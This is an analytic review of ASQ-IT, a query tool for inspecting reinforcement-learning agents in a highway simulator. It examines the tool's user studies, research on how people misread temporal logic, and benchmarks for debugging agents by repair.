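| ASQ-IT | A start, an end and a constraint, chosen from menus | Clips | A simulator, the agent and predicates | – |
| Questions to a robot | An action or a condition in a question template | A sentence with the condition or action | The controller's states and actions, and predicates with phrases | Finding an unknown condition |
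| Query checking | A formula with a hole | Conditions that fit every recording | Labelled recordings | Finding an unknown condition within a pattern over time |
| Trigger querying | A behaviour | Every sequence that guarantees it | A model of the system | Finding unknown sequences of events |
| Task-sequence queries | An ordered list of tasks and agents | "Feasible", or the reasons why not | The policy and a simulator that can start from chosen states | Several agents, and behaviour missing from the first recordings |
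| Rule-status diagnostics | Rules and a time step | The status of each rule and its parts | A complete labelled recording | Progress at a chosen moment |
| STREM | A spatial regular expression | Stretches of frames | Recordings with marked objects | Many stages, exact durations and distances chosen by the user |
| Scenic queries | A scenario program | Matching recordings | Positions, lanes and behaviours of all objects | Reactions of several road users to each other |

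## Can people write and read the queries?

ASQ-IT's users never see the temporal logic, but they must know what each menu option means and which options to combine. In the first of its two published user studies, most laypeople could pick the right query from four options after about ten minutes of training. The study did not test whether they could put together a useful query themselves. Research on temporal logic suggests this is harder, since people make more mistakes writing formulas than reading them.

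### ASQ-IT's first user study

Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants needed no background in AI or logic. They received $4.50, plus 15 cents for each correct answer, and took 32 minutes on average. The researchers excluded two people who finished more than two standard deviations faster than average. That is roughly ten minutes for the whole study, about as long as the training alone was supposed to take.

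The training introduced the Highway environment, some ways AI agents can go wrong, and the ASQ-IT menus. Each part ended with a short quiz. Participants could go back and look up the answers, but they couldn't continue until every answer was right. They then tried out the tool for as long as they liked.

The test had six questions, two of each kind:

- **Clip to query:** watch a video and choose the query that could have produced it.
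- **Text to query:** read a description of some behaviour and choose the query that asks for it.
- **Query to text:** read a query and choose the description that fits it.

Every question had four options and one correct answer, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants did significantly better than chance on all six questions (p < 0.03), and about 90% chose correctly on four of them. With 38 people, a score of about 40% would be enough to beat chance, so the four scores near 90% are much better evidence that people understood the menus than the significance results alone.

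Participants could keep using the tool during the test. Amitai and colleagues point out that it only turns queries into clips, so it couldn't answer the questions directly. But a patient participant could have entered all four options and compared the results with the video or the description. Some correct answers may therefore have come from experimenting with the tool, as people would in practice.

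Two misunderstandings caused about 90% of the wrong answers. One was confusing "behind" with "in front of". Some participants weren't sure whether "behind" meant the agent was behind another car or another car was behind the agent. Clearer wording, such as "there is a car ahead of the agent", might prevent this.

Some participants also misunderstood the constraint, the part of the query about what happens during the clip. Most of them ignored it. In one clip-to-query question, all four options had a plausible start and end, so anyone who ignored the constraint had to guess. The options may have added to the confusion, since "changes" and "stays constant" can match the same clip.

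Some people who got an easy question about constraints wrong went on to answer a harder one correctly. One participant found the instructions hard to understand and wrote that answering questions was "a better way to learn the process". With only four options to choose from, some people probably guessed the harder question correctly, but a few practice questions would be easy to add to the training.

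Participants also rated the tool on a seven-point scale, on which 4 was neutral. The researchers tested whether the ratings for each statement differed from neutral:

| What the statements were about | p-value for each statement | How the paper describes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness: does the tool do its job? | 0.003, 0.005, 0.041, 0.59 | Better than neutral on three, "marginally significant" on the fourth |
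| Efficiency: does it do so without wasting time or effort? | 0.08, 0.56, 0.19, 0.04, 0.02 | Neutral |

A p-value of 0.59 is far from significant, so it is probably a misprint for 0.059. "Neutral" also seems a generous description of the efficiency ratings. Ratings for two of the five statements differed significantly from neutral, and none had a median above 4, so those two differences were probably negative. Participants seem to have thought that the tool worked but took some effort to use. Many said it was confusing at first and easier after some exploration.

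### Recognising a query and composing one

Amitai and colleagues conclude that people with no training in logic can use ASQ-IT to express behaviour through formal queries. Their multiple-choice test doesn't quite support this, because participants only had to recognise queries that the researchers had written. People can often pick the right answer out of four by spotting what is wrong with the other three.

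In practice, a user might start with a vague worry that the car drives badly in heavy traffic. She has to decide which situation would reveal the problem, describe it with the available predicates, and choose one of the 30,000 possible combinations. She then has to judge whether the clips answer her question. The test covered none of these steps. People did write their own queries in the later debugging study, but they were graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning.

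A test of whether people can write queries would be easy to run. Participants could read a description and fill in blank menus, and software could check whether their query matched exactly the same clips as the reference query. If it did, it would count as correct even if it used different menu options. The test would show whether people can express a question as a query, but not whether they can think of a useful question.

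### How people misread temporal logic

Researchers have run tests of this kind for temporal logic itself. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand LTL, the logic of infinite sequences that LTLf is based on. Two of the researchers had attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed, although some listeners knew LTL.

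The researchers first had 90 students at a US university write and answer questions, which helped them identify common mistakes. They then tested 57 more students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated between formulas and English in both directions and judged whether particular sequences satisfied a formula.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always" (`G`). In Highway, for example, someone who wants to say that the agent is in lane 1 whenever there is a car ahead might write `behind → lane-1`, which tests only the first frame. The correct formula is `G(behind → lane-1)`.

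Students also misunderstood "until". About half of the 57 believed that a formula such as `lane-1 U behind` could be true even if no car ever appeared ahead. Others thought the agent had to leave lane 1 as soon as a car appeared ahead.

Some people added an "always" where it didn't belong. To say that the agent stays in lane 1 until it leaves, they would write `(G lane-1) U ¬lane-1`. This formula is true whenever the agent is outside lane 1 in the first frame, because the "until" condition is already met. A search would return only clips that start outside lane 1, when the user wanted clips that start inside it. Greenman and colleagues mistakenly state that nothing can satisfy a formula of this form.

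A later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), covered finite sequences. The researchers tested two classes of students at a UK university and people connected with a research symposium on LTLf. One question was what `G X red` means in each logic. In an endless sequence, it means that a red light is on in every state after the first. No finite sequence can satisfy it, because the last state has no next state. Participants often made mistakes about how long a sequence must be. The researchers also gave LTL questions to students on a US course in embedded systems, before and after their lecture on LTL.

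The table shows the percentage of wrong answers in both studies. The 2022 paper doesn't give an overall error rate for matching sequences to formulas.

| Group | Matching a sequence to a formula | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 US students, LTL (2022 study) | – | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, LTL (2022 study) | – | 15% | 28% |
| 11 US students thinking aloud, LTL (2022 study) | – | 24% | 47% |
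| 22 UK students, LTLf (2024 study) | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 UK students, LTLf (2024 study) | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium respondents, LTLf (2024 study) | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 US students before the lecture, LTL (2024 study) | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 US students after the lecture, LTL (2024 study) | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so comparisons between them are unreliable. They also differed in preparation. The symposium respondents made more mistakes than the UK students, but the students had just had a lecture on LTLf, while the respondents got no explanation of it and only 11 of them claimed to know it well. Within each group, translating English into a formula was always the hardest task, and matching was the easiest wherever the researchers reported it.

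ASQ-IT's menus protect users from these errors because the software adds every "always" and "until", but the developers who write the formulas behind the menus can still make them. The misplaced arrow in ASQ-IT's early template and the missing end condition in "stays constant" are the kind of mistake experts made in these studies. A developer's mistake does more harm than a user's because it affects every query that uses the pattern.

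### Judging what a formula allows

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well people can judge from formulas whether a set of rules would keep a robot safe. The formulas were in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can include numbers and time limits. The 62 participants included members of the public and specialists in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems.

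Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a set of rules for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game for blue. If not, they had to say whether no plan could obey the rules or some plans that obeyed them would lose.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Since half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants approved the rules more often than not, both when the rules guaranteed a win and when they allowed blue to lose. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

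Siu and colleagues presented the rules as a formula, indented English text, or a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but their accuracy did not clearly differ between the three. This suggests that the symbols were only part of the difficulty. Participants also had to imagine every plan that the rules allowed, and they may have stopped once they found one that won.

ASQ-IT's users have an easier job because the tool shows them clips that match a query, so they don't have to imagine what it allows. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend presenting rules together with examples of behaviour that follows them. The comparison is still useful, because a user who checks a query by reading it may approve it too readily, even when it is written in plain English.

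### Typing a question in plain language

If writing formulas is the hard part, a language model could do it. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for planning. Users type goals and questions, and language models translate them for conventional planning software. For example, "never bring kids shopping" becomes an LTLf formula that says the children are never at the store. If no available formula fits the request, the translator is supposed to return nothing.

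The researchers tested the system on 131 people, who had to plan a family's afternoon with too many activities for the time available. One group of 66 could type questions or choose from suggestions, while the other 65 filled in question templates. The typing group rated their interface as more helpful but scored about the same on the task, averaging 20.8 points out of 27, compared with 20.5 for the template group.

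The study did not measure how accurately the system writes LTLf, because the researchers switched off the translation of new goals so that everyone would work on the same problem. They checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that in 91 of them the system had correctly identified both the type of question and the goals it was about. Most of the failures were harmless, such as an unnecessary request for clarification.

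Even the 91% may be too high for questions people write themselves. About 62% of all the questions were suggestions that the system had written and participants had clicked on. If the 100 questions contained the same share of suggestions and the system understood all of those, it understood only about three-quarters of the typed ones. The researchers had added the suggestions because laypeople in a pilot study often struggled to think of questions.

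*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to explain trained agents. Its example agent controls two pumps that keep the water in a set of tanks at the right level. A user might ask why the agent raised the voltage of a pump, or what would have happened with a simpler controller. A language model chooses a suitable explanation tool. One tool estimates which measurements influenced the action most, another shows the agent's expected rewards and their timing, and three more simulate alternatives.

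The researchers wrote 90 test questions and counted how often each model chose the right tool. GPT-4.1 was right 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples, and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tested, GPT-4.1-nano, was right 88.7% of the time with examples and 85.0% without. Most errors were on questions that fitted more than one tool, such as a request to "keep the same action".

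These scores are encouraging, and newer models would probably do better. But the same people wrote the questions and designed the tools, so the questions may have been unusually clear. The experiments also included no outside users. Choosing one of five tools is easier than writing a temporal formula, in which a single missing "always" can change which clips match.

### How a wrong translation could go unnoticed

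Suppose a user asks ASQ-IT in plain language for clips in which the agent moves from lane 1 to lane 4 with no car ahead at any point. The correct formula is

`lane-1 ∧ G ¬behind ∧ FG lane-4`

A language model might leave out the G:

`lane-1 ∧ ¬behind ∧ FG lane-4`

This requires a clear road only in the first frame. If a car appears ahead later in only a few of the matching clips, the first four videos may well include none of them, and the user would have no reason to suspect a mistake. She could still discover it by watching more clips.

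A formula that is too strict is harder to detect than one that is too loose. Suppose a user wants to see what the agent does when it is behind a car, so she types "the agent is driving behind a car". The model writes `G behind`, which requires a car ahead in every frame. Every clip the search returns will fit her request. But the search leaves out all the clips in which the agent moves into a free lane, so she may conclude that it never does.

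The software could translate the formula back into English for her to confirm. Greenman and colleagues' results suggest that people read formulas more accurately than they write them, but Siu and colleagues' results suggest that they may still approve a wrong one.

Another approach would be to show her a clip that fits one reading of her request but not the other. The search can find one with the formula `behind ∧ ¬G behind`, which matches clips that start with a car ahead but don't have one throughout. She would only have to say whether the clip should count. This resembles the matching task, the easiest in the 2024 study. But the software would need to detect that the request might be ambiguous, and a language model that assigns a high probability to the wrong reading might not output the other one.

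### The case for keeping menus

Amitai and colleagues intend to add a language model, but they are cautious about plain-language input because menus keep people to queries the tool can handle. They also cite research on *cognitive forcing*, making people think before they accept an AI system's answer. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this reduces over-reliance. Choosing each condition from a menu might have a similar effect, but the ASQ-IT studies didn't test this.

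Another advantage of menus is that the chosen conditions stay on the screen. A user who gets strange clips can look back and see that she picked "in front of" instead of "behind", which she couldn't do if the formula were hidden.

A tool could combine the two by having the language model fill in the menus and letting the user correct them before the search. The model could still choose the wrong option, but it couldn't write a formula that the menus don't offer. If the user asked for clips in which the agent brakes hard, the model should leave the menus blank and report that no Highway predicate describes speed. It might instead choose a loosely related predicate, such as "behind", so the tool should also list any part of the request that the model left out.

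## Finding a fault by query: the experiment

In a second user study, Amitai and colleagues tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find a fault in an agent. They built a simulated car that drives normally until it is in a certain position and badly from then on, and asked 13 graduate students to work out which position triggered the bad driving. Four of the eight students who used ASQ-IT identified the position exactly, compared with one of the five who watched clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS. These groups are too small to establish that ASQ-IT is better, and the HIGHLIGHTS users had made better guesses at the start.

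### A car with two policies

The faulty car combined two separately trained policies. Policy A drove normally from the beginning of an episode until the car met a chosen condition, the *trigger*, and then policy B took over. Amitai and colleagues wanted to imitate an agent that copes well until it meets a situation missing from its training.

They built two such cars:

- **Plain-TopLane:** policy B makes for the top lane. The trigger is being in lane 4 and below another car.
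- **Plain-Collision:** policy B tries to hit other cars. The trigger is being in lane 2 and above another car.

"Above" and "below" refer to the screen, where lane 1 is at the top, so a car in lane 2 is above a car next to it in lane 3.

Amitai and colleagues don't mention any way for policy A to regain control, so policy B presumably drives until the episode ends. If so, the car's behaviour depends on its past as well as its present position. When it is above another car in lane 3, it drives normally if the trigger has never occurred, and tries to crash if it has. A search for clips that start in lane 3 and above another car could return clips of both behaviours. Those in which the car tries to crash would wrongly suggest that the fault doesn't depend on lane 2.

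### The participants and their tasks

All 13 students had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Each received $15 for a session that lasted 45 minutes on average. Yotam Amitai sat with each student and encouraged them to think aloud, while software recorded their screen, their voice and everything they did with the tool. The researchers assigned more people to ASQ-IT because they mainly wanted to see how people used it.

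ASQ-IT users searched for clips, up to four at a time, while HIGHLIGHTS users went through a fixed series of 40.

The session had three tasks:

1. **Elimination.** Participants investigated the Plain-TopLane car with their tool. They chose the trigger from four options and described how the car's behaviour changed.
2. **Hypothesis.** They watched two videos of the Plain-Collision car in which both the trigger and the change were visible. The researchers told them that the car was trying to hit others and asked what might have set it off. Participants could give several hypotheses and had to explain how they would test each one.
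3. **Verification.** They used their tool to test these hypotheses, could add new ones, and then gave a single final answer.

The researchers scored the answers to the second and third tasks from 0 to 3:

| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated to the trigger |
| 1 | Partly right, such as naming only one of the two conditions |
| 2 | The exact trigger, among several hypotheses |
| 3 | The exact trigger alone |

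Nobody could score 2 for the final answer, because it had to be a single hypothesis.

### Participant A3's session

Amitai and colleagues describe one session in detail. Participant A3, an ASQ-IT user, spent nine minutes on the instructions, including four minutes trying out the menus.

In the elimination task, A3 first entered option one, lane 3 and below another car, as the start condition. Eight clips showed nothing suspicious. A3 then added lane 1 as the end condition, hoping to see a crash on the way. Amitai had to explain that failed attempts wouldn't appear, and that the change in behaviour wasn't necessarily a collision. When A3 reached the third option, lane 4 and below another car, the agent's car moved to lane 1 in all 12 clips. A3 was so confident this was the trigger that they didn't test the fourth option.

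For the second task, A3 watched the two videos of the Plain-Collision car and noticed that it was above another car in both. It was also in lane 2 both times, but that could have been a coincidence. A3 therefore proposed two hypotheses:

- The trigger is being above another car in lane 2.
- The trigger is being above another car in any lane.

A3 planned to search for clips of the car above another car in lane 2 to reproduce the fault, then for clips of it above another car in a different lane to try to refute the first hypothesis. They also wanted to watch some random clips to learn what normal driving looked like. A3 rated their confidence at 5 out of 7 because they had seen only two videos.

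The verification task took eight minutes, in which A3 made seven queries and watched 28 clips. The first query used lane 2 and "above" as the start condition, and A3 said of the car in the clips that "it looks like it's starting to lose control". A3 then removed the lane and asked only for "above". Most of the clips still showed the car in lane 2, so A3 couldn't use them to tell the two hypotheses apart. A3 next specified other lanes, such as lane 3 for the start and lane 4 for the end. A3 also thought of a third possibility, that lane 2 alone was the trigger, and quickly ruled it out with another query. A3's final answer, given with a confidence of 6, was lane 2 and above another car, which was exactly right.

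A3's method was sound. Two conditions had occurred together, so A3 looked for clips with one but not the other. HIGHLIGHTS users could see such clips only if their 40 happened to include them. But the query for clips ending in lane 4 excluded any in which the car crashed in lane 3, and those were among the most likely to prove A3 wrong.

### The scores

The table gives the results for all 13 participants. The last three columns refer to the verification task.

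| Participant | Score before verification | Final score | New hypotheses | Queries | Clips watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 24 |
| A3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 28 |
| A4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 24 |
| A5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| A6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| A7 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 72 |
| A8 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 48 |
| **ASQ-IT mean** | **1.0** | **1.88** | **1.13** | **6.4** | **30** |
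| H1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | – | 21 |
| H2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 59 |
| H3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | – | 30 |
| H4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 18 |
| H5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 108 |
| **HIGHLIGHTS mean** | **2.0** | **1.4** | **0.2** | – | **47.2** |

Amitai and colleagues conclude from these results and the interviews that ASQ-IT had a clear advantage, but the final scores support this only weakly. Amitai and colleagues report no significance test. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.56 for their counts of exact answers (four out of eight against one out of five), so a difference this large would often arise by chance even if the tools were equally good. If the true success rates were 50% and 20%, a study would need roughly 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

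The HIGHLIGHTS users' early lead is just as uncertain. Four of the five had the exact trigger among their first hypotheses, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.10.

ASQ-IT users gained 0.88 points on average during verification, while HIGHLIGHTS users lost 0.6. If the 13 individual changes were divided into groups of eight and five in all 1,287 possible ways, about 5% of the divisions would produce a gap at least this wide. However, H1's first score of 3 seems to be a mistake. H1 gave two hypotheses, so the most they could score was 2, and the group's published standard deviation of 0.45 also fits a 2 and not a 3. With that correction, the HIGHLIGHTS mean before verification falls from 2.0 to 1.8, and the share of divisions with a gap at least as wide rises from 5% to 9%.

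The scoring also exaggerates some of the changes. Anyone who had a 2 before verification had to go up or down, because the final answer couldn't score 2. A3 gained a point for choosing between two hypotheses, one of which was already right. It is clearer to count who had the exact trigger before and after:

| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Had the exact trigger before verification | 2 | 4 |
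| … and gave it as their final answer | 2 | 1 |
| Didn't have it before verification | 6 | 1 |
| … and gave it as their final answer | 2 | 0 |

Two ASQ-IT users, A1 and A7, discovered the trigger during verification. Only one HIGHLIGHTS user had anything left to discover, so the study can't show whether HIGHLIGHTS is worse for discovery. The larger contrast is that three HIGHLIGHTS users abandoned the right answer for one that was only partly right.

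HIGHLIGHTS may have misled them. Its users complained that the clips often showed the moments before a crash but not what led up to them. If policy B stays in control after the trigger, such a clip could show the car driving into others from lane 3. A viewer could take that as evidence that the trigger doesn't require lane 2, and might reasonably settle for "above another car".

ASQ-IT users watched an average of 30 clips, compared with 47.2 for HIGHLIGHTS users, but much of the gap comes from H5, who watched 108. The medians are 24 and 30. Only 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips were available, so the counts for H2 and H5 must include repeat viewings. More searching didn't reliably lead to better answers. A1 found the trigger with two queries and eight clips, while A5 made eight queries and reached a partial answer.

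### How people tested their ideas

The session recordings are better evidence of what ASQ-IT adds. In the elimination task, all eight ASQ-IT users found the right option. Six recognised it as soon as they searched for it, and two needed more queries to be sure. One had trouble at first with the constraint menus, but the others found the task easy.

Amitai and colleagues don't report how many of the five HIGHLIGHTS users chose the right option. Four of the users tried to match each clip to one of the options, and the fifth looked for patterns first and then compared them with the list. All five relied mainly on which option they had seen most often. This is a poor basis for an answer, because a situation can be common in the clips without affecting the car.

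Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their hypotheses during verification, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. According to the published counts, these are the people who raised at least one new hypothesis, so "revised" doesn't necessarily mean they changed their answer. For example, A3 counts as having revised but returned to their first idea.

A7 changed their mind most. They first suspected that the car was speeding up to catch others ahead of it, a hypothesis that scored 0. After nine queries and 72 clips, they noticed the real pattern. Another ASQ-IT user, probably A2, who kept a partial hypothesis after 24 clips, became more confident in an answer that was only partly right. Amitai and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias. A query tool lets people look for counterexamples, but they have to think to do so.

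HIGHLIGHTS users did think of it but couldn't act on it. Three of them lost confidence because they had no way to see the clips they needed. H5 explained that more of the same clips wouldn't help, "because I need to refute". ASQ-IT users who lost confidence did so mostly because the clips contradicted their hypothesis or they realised they hadn't found the exact answer.

ASQ-IT users also reported higher satisfaction and felt more in control. Their suggestions were mostly for extra features, whereas the HIGHLIGHTS users' comments were mostly complaints. This is consistent with the other results, but it is weak evidence about accuracy.

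The early lead of the HIGHLIGHTS users remains unexplained. They based their hypotheses on the kind of trigger they had seen in the elimination task, a lane combined with a position. Three of the eight ASQ-IT users instead suggested causes that nobody had mentioned, such as speed or changing lanes. Amitai and colleagues wonder whether using ASQ-IT encourages broader thinking, which could help or hinder depending on the task. In this study it hindered, because the second trigger had the same form as the first. With so few participants, the difference may also have been due to chance.

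### Limits of the study

Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small because each participant needed a long interview. They tested only one task in one environment. Their participants were graduate students, so the results may not apply to laypeople. They also expect static summaries to work better for some purposes, such as getting a general impression of an agent. One of their ideas for future work is to let people start with HIGHLIGHTS and then use ASQ-IT to investigate more closely.

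They also accept that the experimenter probably influenced the participants, but argue that the comparison is still valid because he was present for both groups. This is only partly convincing, because Amitai had helped build ASQ-IT and knew the right answers, and a tool with menus gives people more to ask about than a "next" button. His explanations to A3 corrected a misunderstanding of the search and narrowed down what to look for. He also did most of the analysis of the recordings. Ofra Amir independently analysed three of the 13 sessions, and their agreement was high (0.93, where 1 is perfect).

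Another limit of the design is that the trigger combined two predicates from ASQ-IT's menus, lane 2 and "above". Four lanes and four positions give only 16 such pairs, and two are impossible because a car can't be below another in lane 1 or above another in lane 4. A user could have searched for each of the remaining 14 and watched four clips of each, 56 in total, which is fewer than A7 watched. HIGHLIGHTS users had no comparable list to work through.

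A real fault may not correspond to anything in the menus. If the car had gone wrong whenever it was gaining quickly on the car ahead, no query could have specified the trigger, and participants who suspected speed would have been partly right but unable to test their idea. The task was also easier than real debugging because participants knew there was a single trigger, had been told what the fault was, and had seen two examples of it. The study therefore shows how people search for a fault that the query language can describe, but not how often real faults are of that kind.

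### Measuring debugging help by prediction

Asking people to name a planted trigger is only one way to measure how well an explanation helps with debugging. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, collect several others. They object that researchers often rely on participants' opinions, such as how well they feel they understand an agent, and recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation. They list five measures for debugging:

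| Measure | What the researchers record | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Whether people can predict what the agent will do next | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long episodes |
| Goal | Whether people can pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Requires several agents trained with different rewards |
| Sub-goal | Whether people can predict what the agent will try to achieve next | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
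| Counterfactual policy | Whether people can identify a change to the state that would make the agent act differently | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Time taken | How long people need to answer | Very noisy |

The trigger task in the ASQ-IT study is closest to the counterfactual measure, since participants had to find the condition that changes the car's behaviour. The researchers could usefully have added a prediction test, showing participants a normally driving car about to come up above another one in lane 3 and asking whether it would carry on normally. Someone who believed that "above" was the whole trigger would have got this wrong. Participants who understood the pattern but described it badly would also have received credit for understanding it.

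Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that receives no explanation. The ASQ-IT study had no such group. Participants formed their first hypotheses about the Plain-Collision car from two videos, before using their tool on it. After using the tool, HIGHLIGHTS users gave worse answers on average. People who spent another eight minutes thinking about the two videos might have done better than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. Without that group, we cannot tell whether ASQ-IT helped, HIGHLIGHTS did harm, or both.

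### Measuring it by repair

A developer wants to fix the agent as well as understand it. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose EvalXRL, a benchmark that directly measures how much an explanation method helps with fixing the agent. They cite the ASQ-IT study as a reason for letting users query an explanation method repeatedly, but they note that the study's HIGHLIGHTS users began with better hypotheses, so they treat the benefit of repeated questions as still to be tested.

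In EvalXRL, the user is a *coding agent*, a large language model that can read and edit files, run programs and retrain the faulty agent. One run has four steps:

1. The researchers plant a fault in an agent's training code or environment.
2. They give the coding agent the faulty agent, its source code and one explanation method.
3. The coding agent looks for the fault, using the method as often as its budget allows, and submits a repaired agent.
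4. A separate program, which the coding agent cannot change, measures how well the repaired agent performs.

The repair score is

score = (P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

P_post is the performance of the repaired agent, P_broken that of the faulty one, and P_clean that of an agent without the fault. If the fault lowers performance from 100 points to 40 and the repair brings it back to 85, the score is (85 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.75. If the repair instead lowered performance to 25, the formula would give −0.25, which the limit raises to 0. Rachum and colleagues plan to report the value before the limit is applied too, because otherwise a harmful repair and a useless one would both score 0.

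A good coding agent may fix the fault without any explanation. EvalXRL therefore includes a control in which the agent gets the code, the parameters and the environment but no explanation method. The main result for each method is its score minus the score of this control. If the agent scores 0.75 with a method and 0.60 without one, the method's result is 0.15. In a second control, the agent gets a plain description of the fault, which gives a rough upper limit for what an explanation could achieve. The researchers plan at least six runs for every combination of fault and method, because reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run.

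No results seem to have appeared by October 2026. Rachum and colleagues describe their paper as preliminary and leave the pilot run to a follow-up. They don't include ASQ-IT in their list of methods to test. They list HIGHLIGHTS last and expect to start with only the first three or four methods.

Even a good score on EvalXRL might not carry over to people. Language models read structured text differently from the way people look at pictures, as Rachum and colleagues acknowledge, and video clips may suit people better than coding agents. They suggest checking the results in interviews with about 12 people who know software engineering. The benchmark also gives the coding agent full access to the code, whereas ASQ-IT treats the policy as a black box. With that access, the fault in the ASQ-IT study would be far too easy to find, because anyone who could read the program would see the line that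 switches policies.

EvalXRL doesn't require the coding agent to name the cause. Rachum and colleagues considered scoring whether it identified the cause, but expected the judgement to be subjective and unreliable. A change that works can therefore score well as a repair without addressing the origin of the fault. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failures of language-model agents, gives an example. An agent skips the company's refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount leads to success, so both count as valid repairs, although only the first deals with the original mistake.

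*ACED-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for language-model agents, avoids this by scoring both the proposed fix and the agent's account of what causes what. It measures the fix much as EvalXRL does, by how much of the best available improvement it achieves, and requires at least 90%. The account must be largely correct, which the benchmark can check because its simulated worlds have a known causal structure.

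## Why matching clips may not show the cause of a failure

Matching clips show what was happening when a fault occurred. Several explanations may fit the same clips, and the right one may involve something that has no predicate or that happened before the clip began. A user who identifies the right condition may still not know why the agent responds to it or what went wrong in training. To find out, the user usually has to change something and run the agent again.

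### Three meanings of "cause"

Suppose the car in the highway simulator tries to hit others whenever it is in lane 2 and above another car. A developer who asks for the cause may want to know any of three things:

- The *trigger* is the condition that sets off the behaviour, in this case being in lane 2 and above another car.
- The *feature* is whatever the policy responds to in its input. The input contains positions and speeds but no lane numbers, so the network may be responding to its own y-value of 4, which is the middle of lane 2.
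- The *training error* is the mistake that made the policy respond in this way. For example, the training traffic may never have put a car next to the agent in lane 2, or a bug in the reward code may have paid the agent for collisions there.

Someone who knows the trigger can keep the car out of that position, but only on roads like the one in the recordings. If the lanes were 5 metres wide instead of 4, the middle of lane 2 would be at y = 5. A policy that responds to y = 4 might then go wrong only while the car was changing into or out of lane 2. The developer needs to know the feature to predict this. To repair the agent and look for other damage from the same mistake, the developer needs to know the training error.

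The ASQ-IT debugging study didn't separate the feature that matching clips share, the trigger of the failure, and the training error behind it. Amitai and colleagues wrote the switch between the two policies by hand, using the same predicates as the search menus, so the shared feature was also the trigger. There was no training error to find, because they had deliberately trained the second policy to hit other cars. A participant who got full marks had therefore explained the failure completely. With a real agent, a developer who gave the same answer would still need to find out whether the feature triggers the failure and what went wrong in training.

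### Conditions that occur together

Even the trigger can be hard to identify from clips. Suppose a user searches for clips in which the agent starts above another car, and the library contains 100 of them. In 80, the agent is in lane 2 and tries to crash. In the other 20, it is in lane 1 or 3 and drives normally. The software shows four clips at random. The chance that all four are faulty is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) ≈ 40%.

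In that case she would probably conclude that being above another car is enough to set off the fault. Watching more clips helps only slowly, since the chance of seeing only clips that show the fault is still 16% after eight clips and 6% after 12.

She would do better to search for cases that could prove her wrong and count the faults in each group. She would start with clips in which the agent is above another car but not in lane 2. ASQ-IT has no "not in" option, so this takes two queries, one for lane 1 and one for lane 3. Lane 4 needs no query because there is no lane below it for the other car. All 20 clips would show normal driving, so being above another car can't be the whole trigger.

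She also needs clips of the agent in lane 2 without another car below it. Here are two possible results, both consistent with the original 100 clips:

| Starting position | Faulty clips, case 1 | Faulty clips, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lane 2, above another car | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Other lanes, above another car | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Lane 2, not above another car | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

In case 1, the fault requires both lane 2 and "above", while in case 2, lane 2 is enough and "above" is irrelevant. Comparing these cases with the menus is awkward because a car can be behind one car and above another at the same time. A search for lane 2 and "behind" may return clips in which the agent is also above a car, and the user would have to sort them by eye.

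Even a fault that happened in 14% of such situations would have about a 5% chance of being absent from all 20 clips. To get the counts, somebody must also watch every clip and judge whether it is faulty, unless the expert has written a predicate that detects the fault itself, such as one for collisions.

Counting clips can't show which of two conditions causes a failure if the two always occur together in the library. Suppose the agent enters lane 2 only in heavy traffic, and all 20 clips from other lanes come from quiet roads. The counts would then fit "heavy traffic" as well as "lane 2". A larger library wouldn't help, because the agent's policy keeps it out of lane 2 on quiet roads. The reasons generated by Hayes and Shah's system for questioning robots have the same problem, because they also come from comparing labels.

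### Causes that no predicate describes

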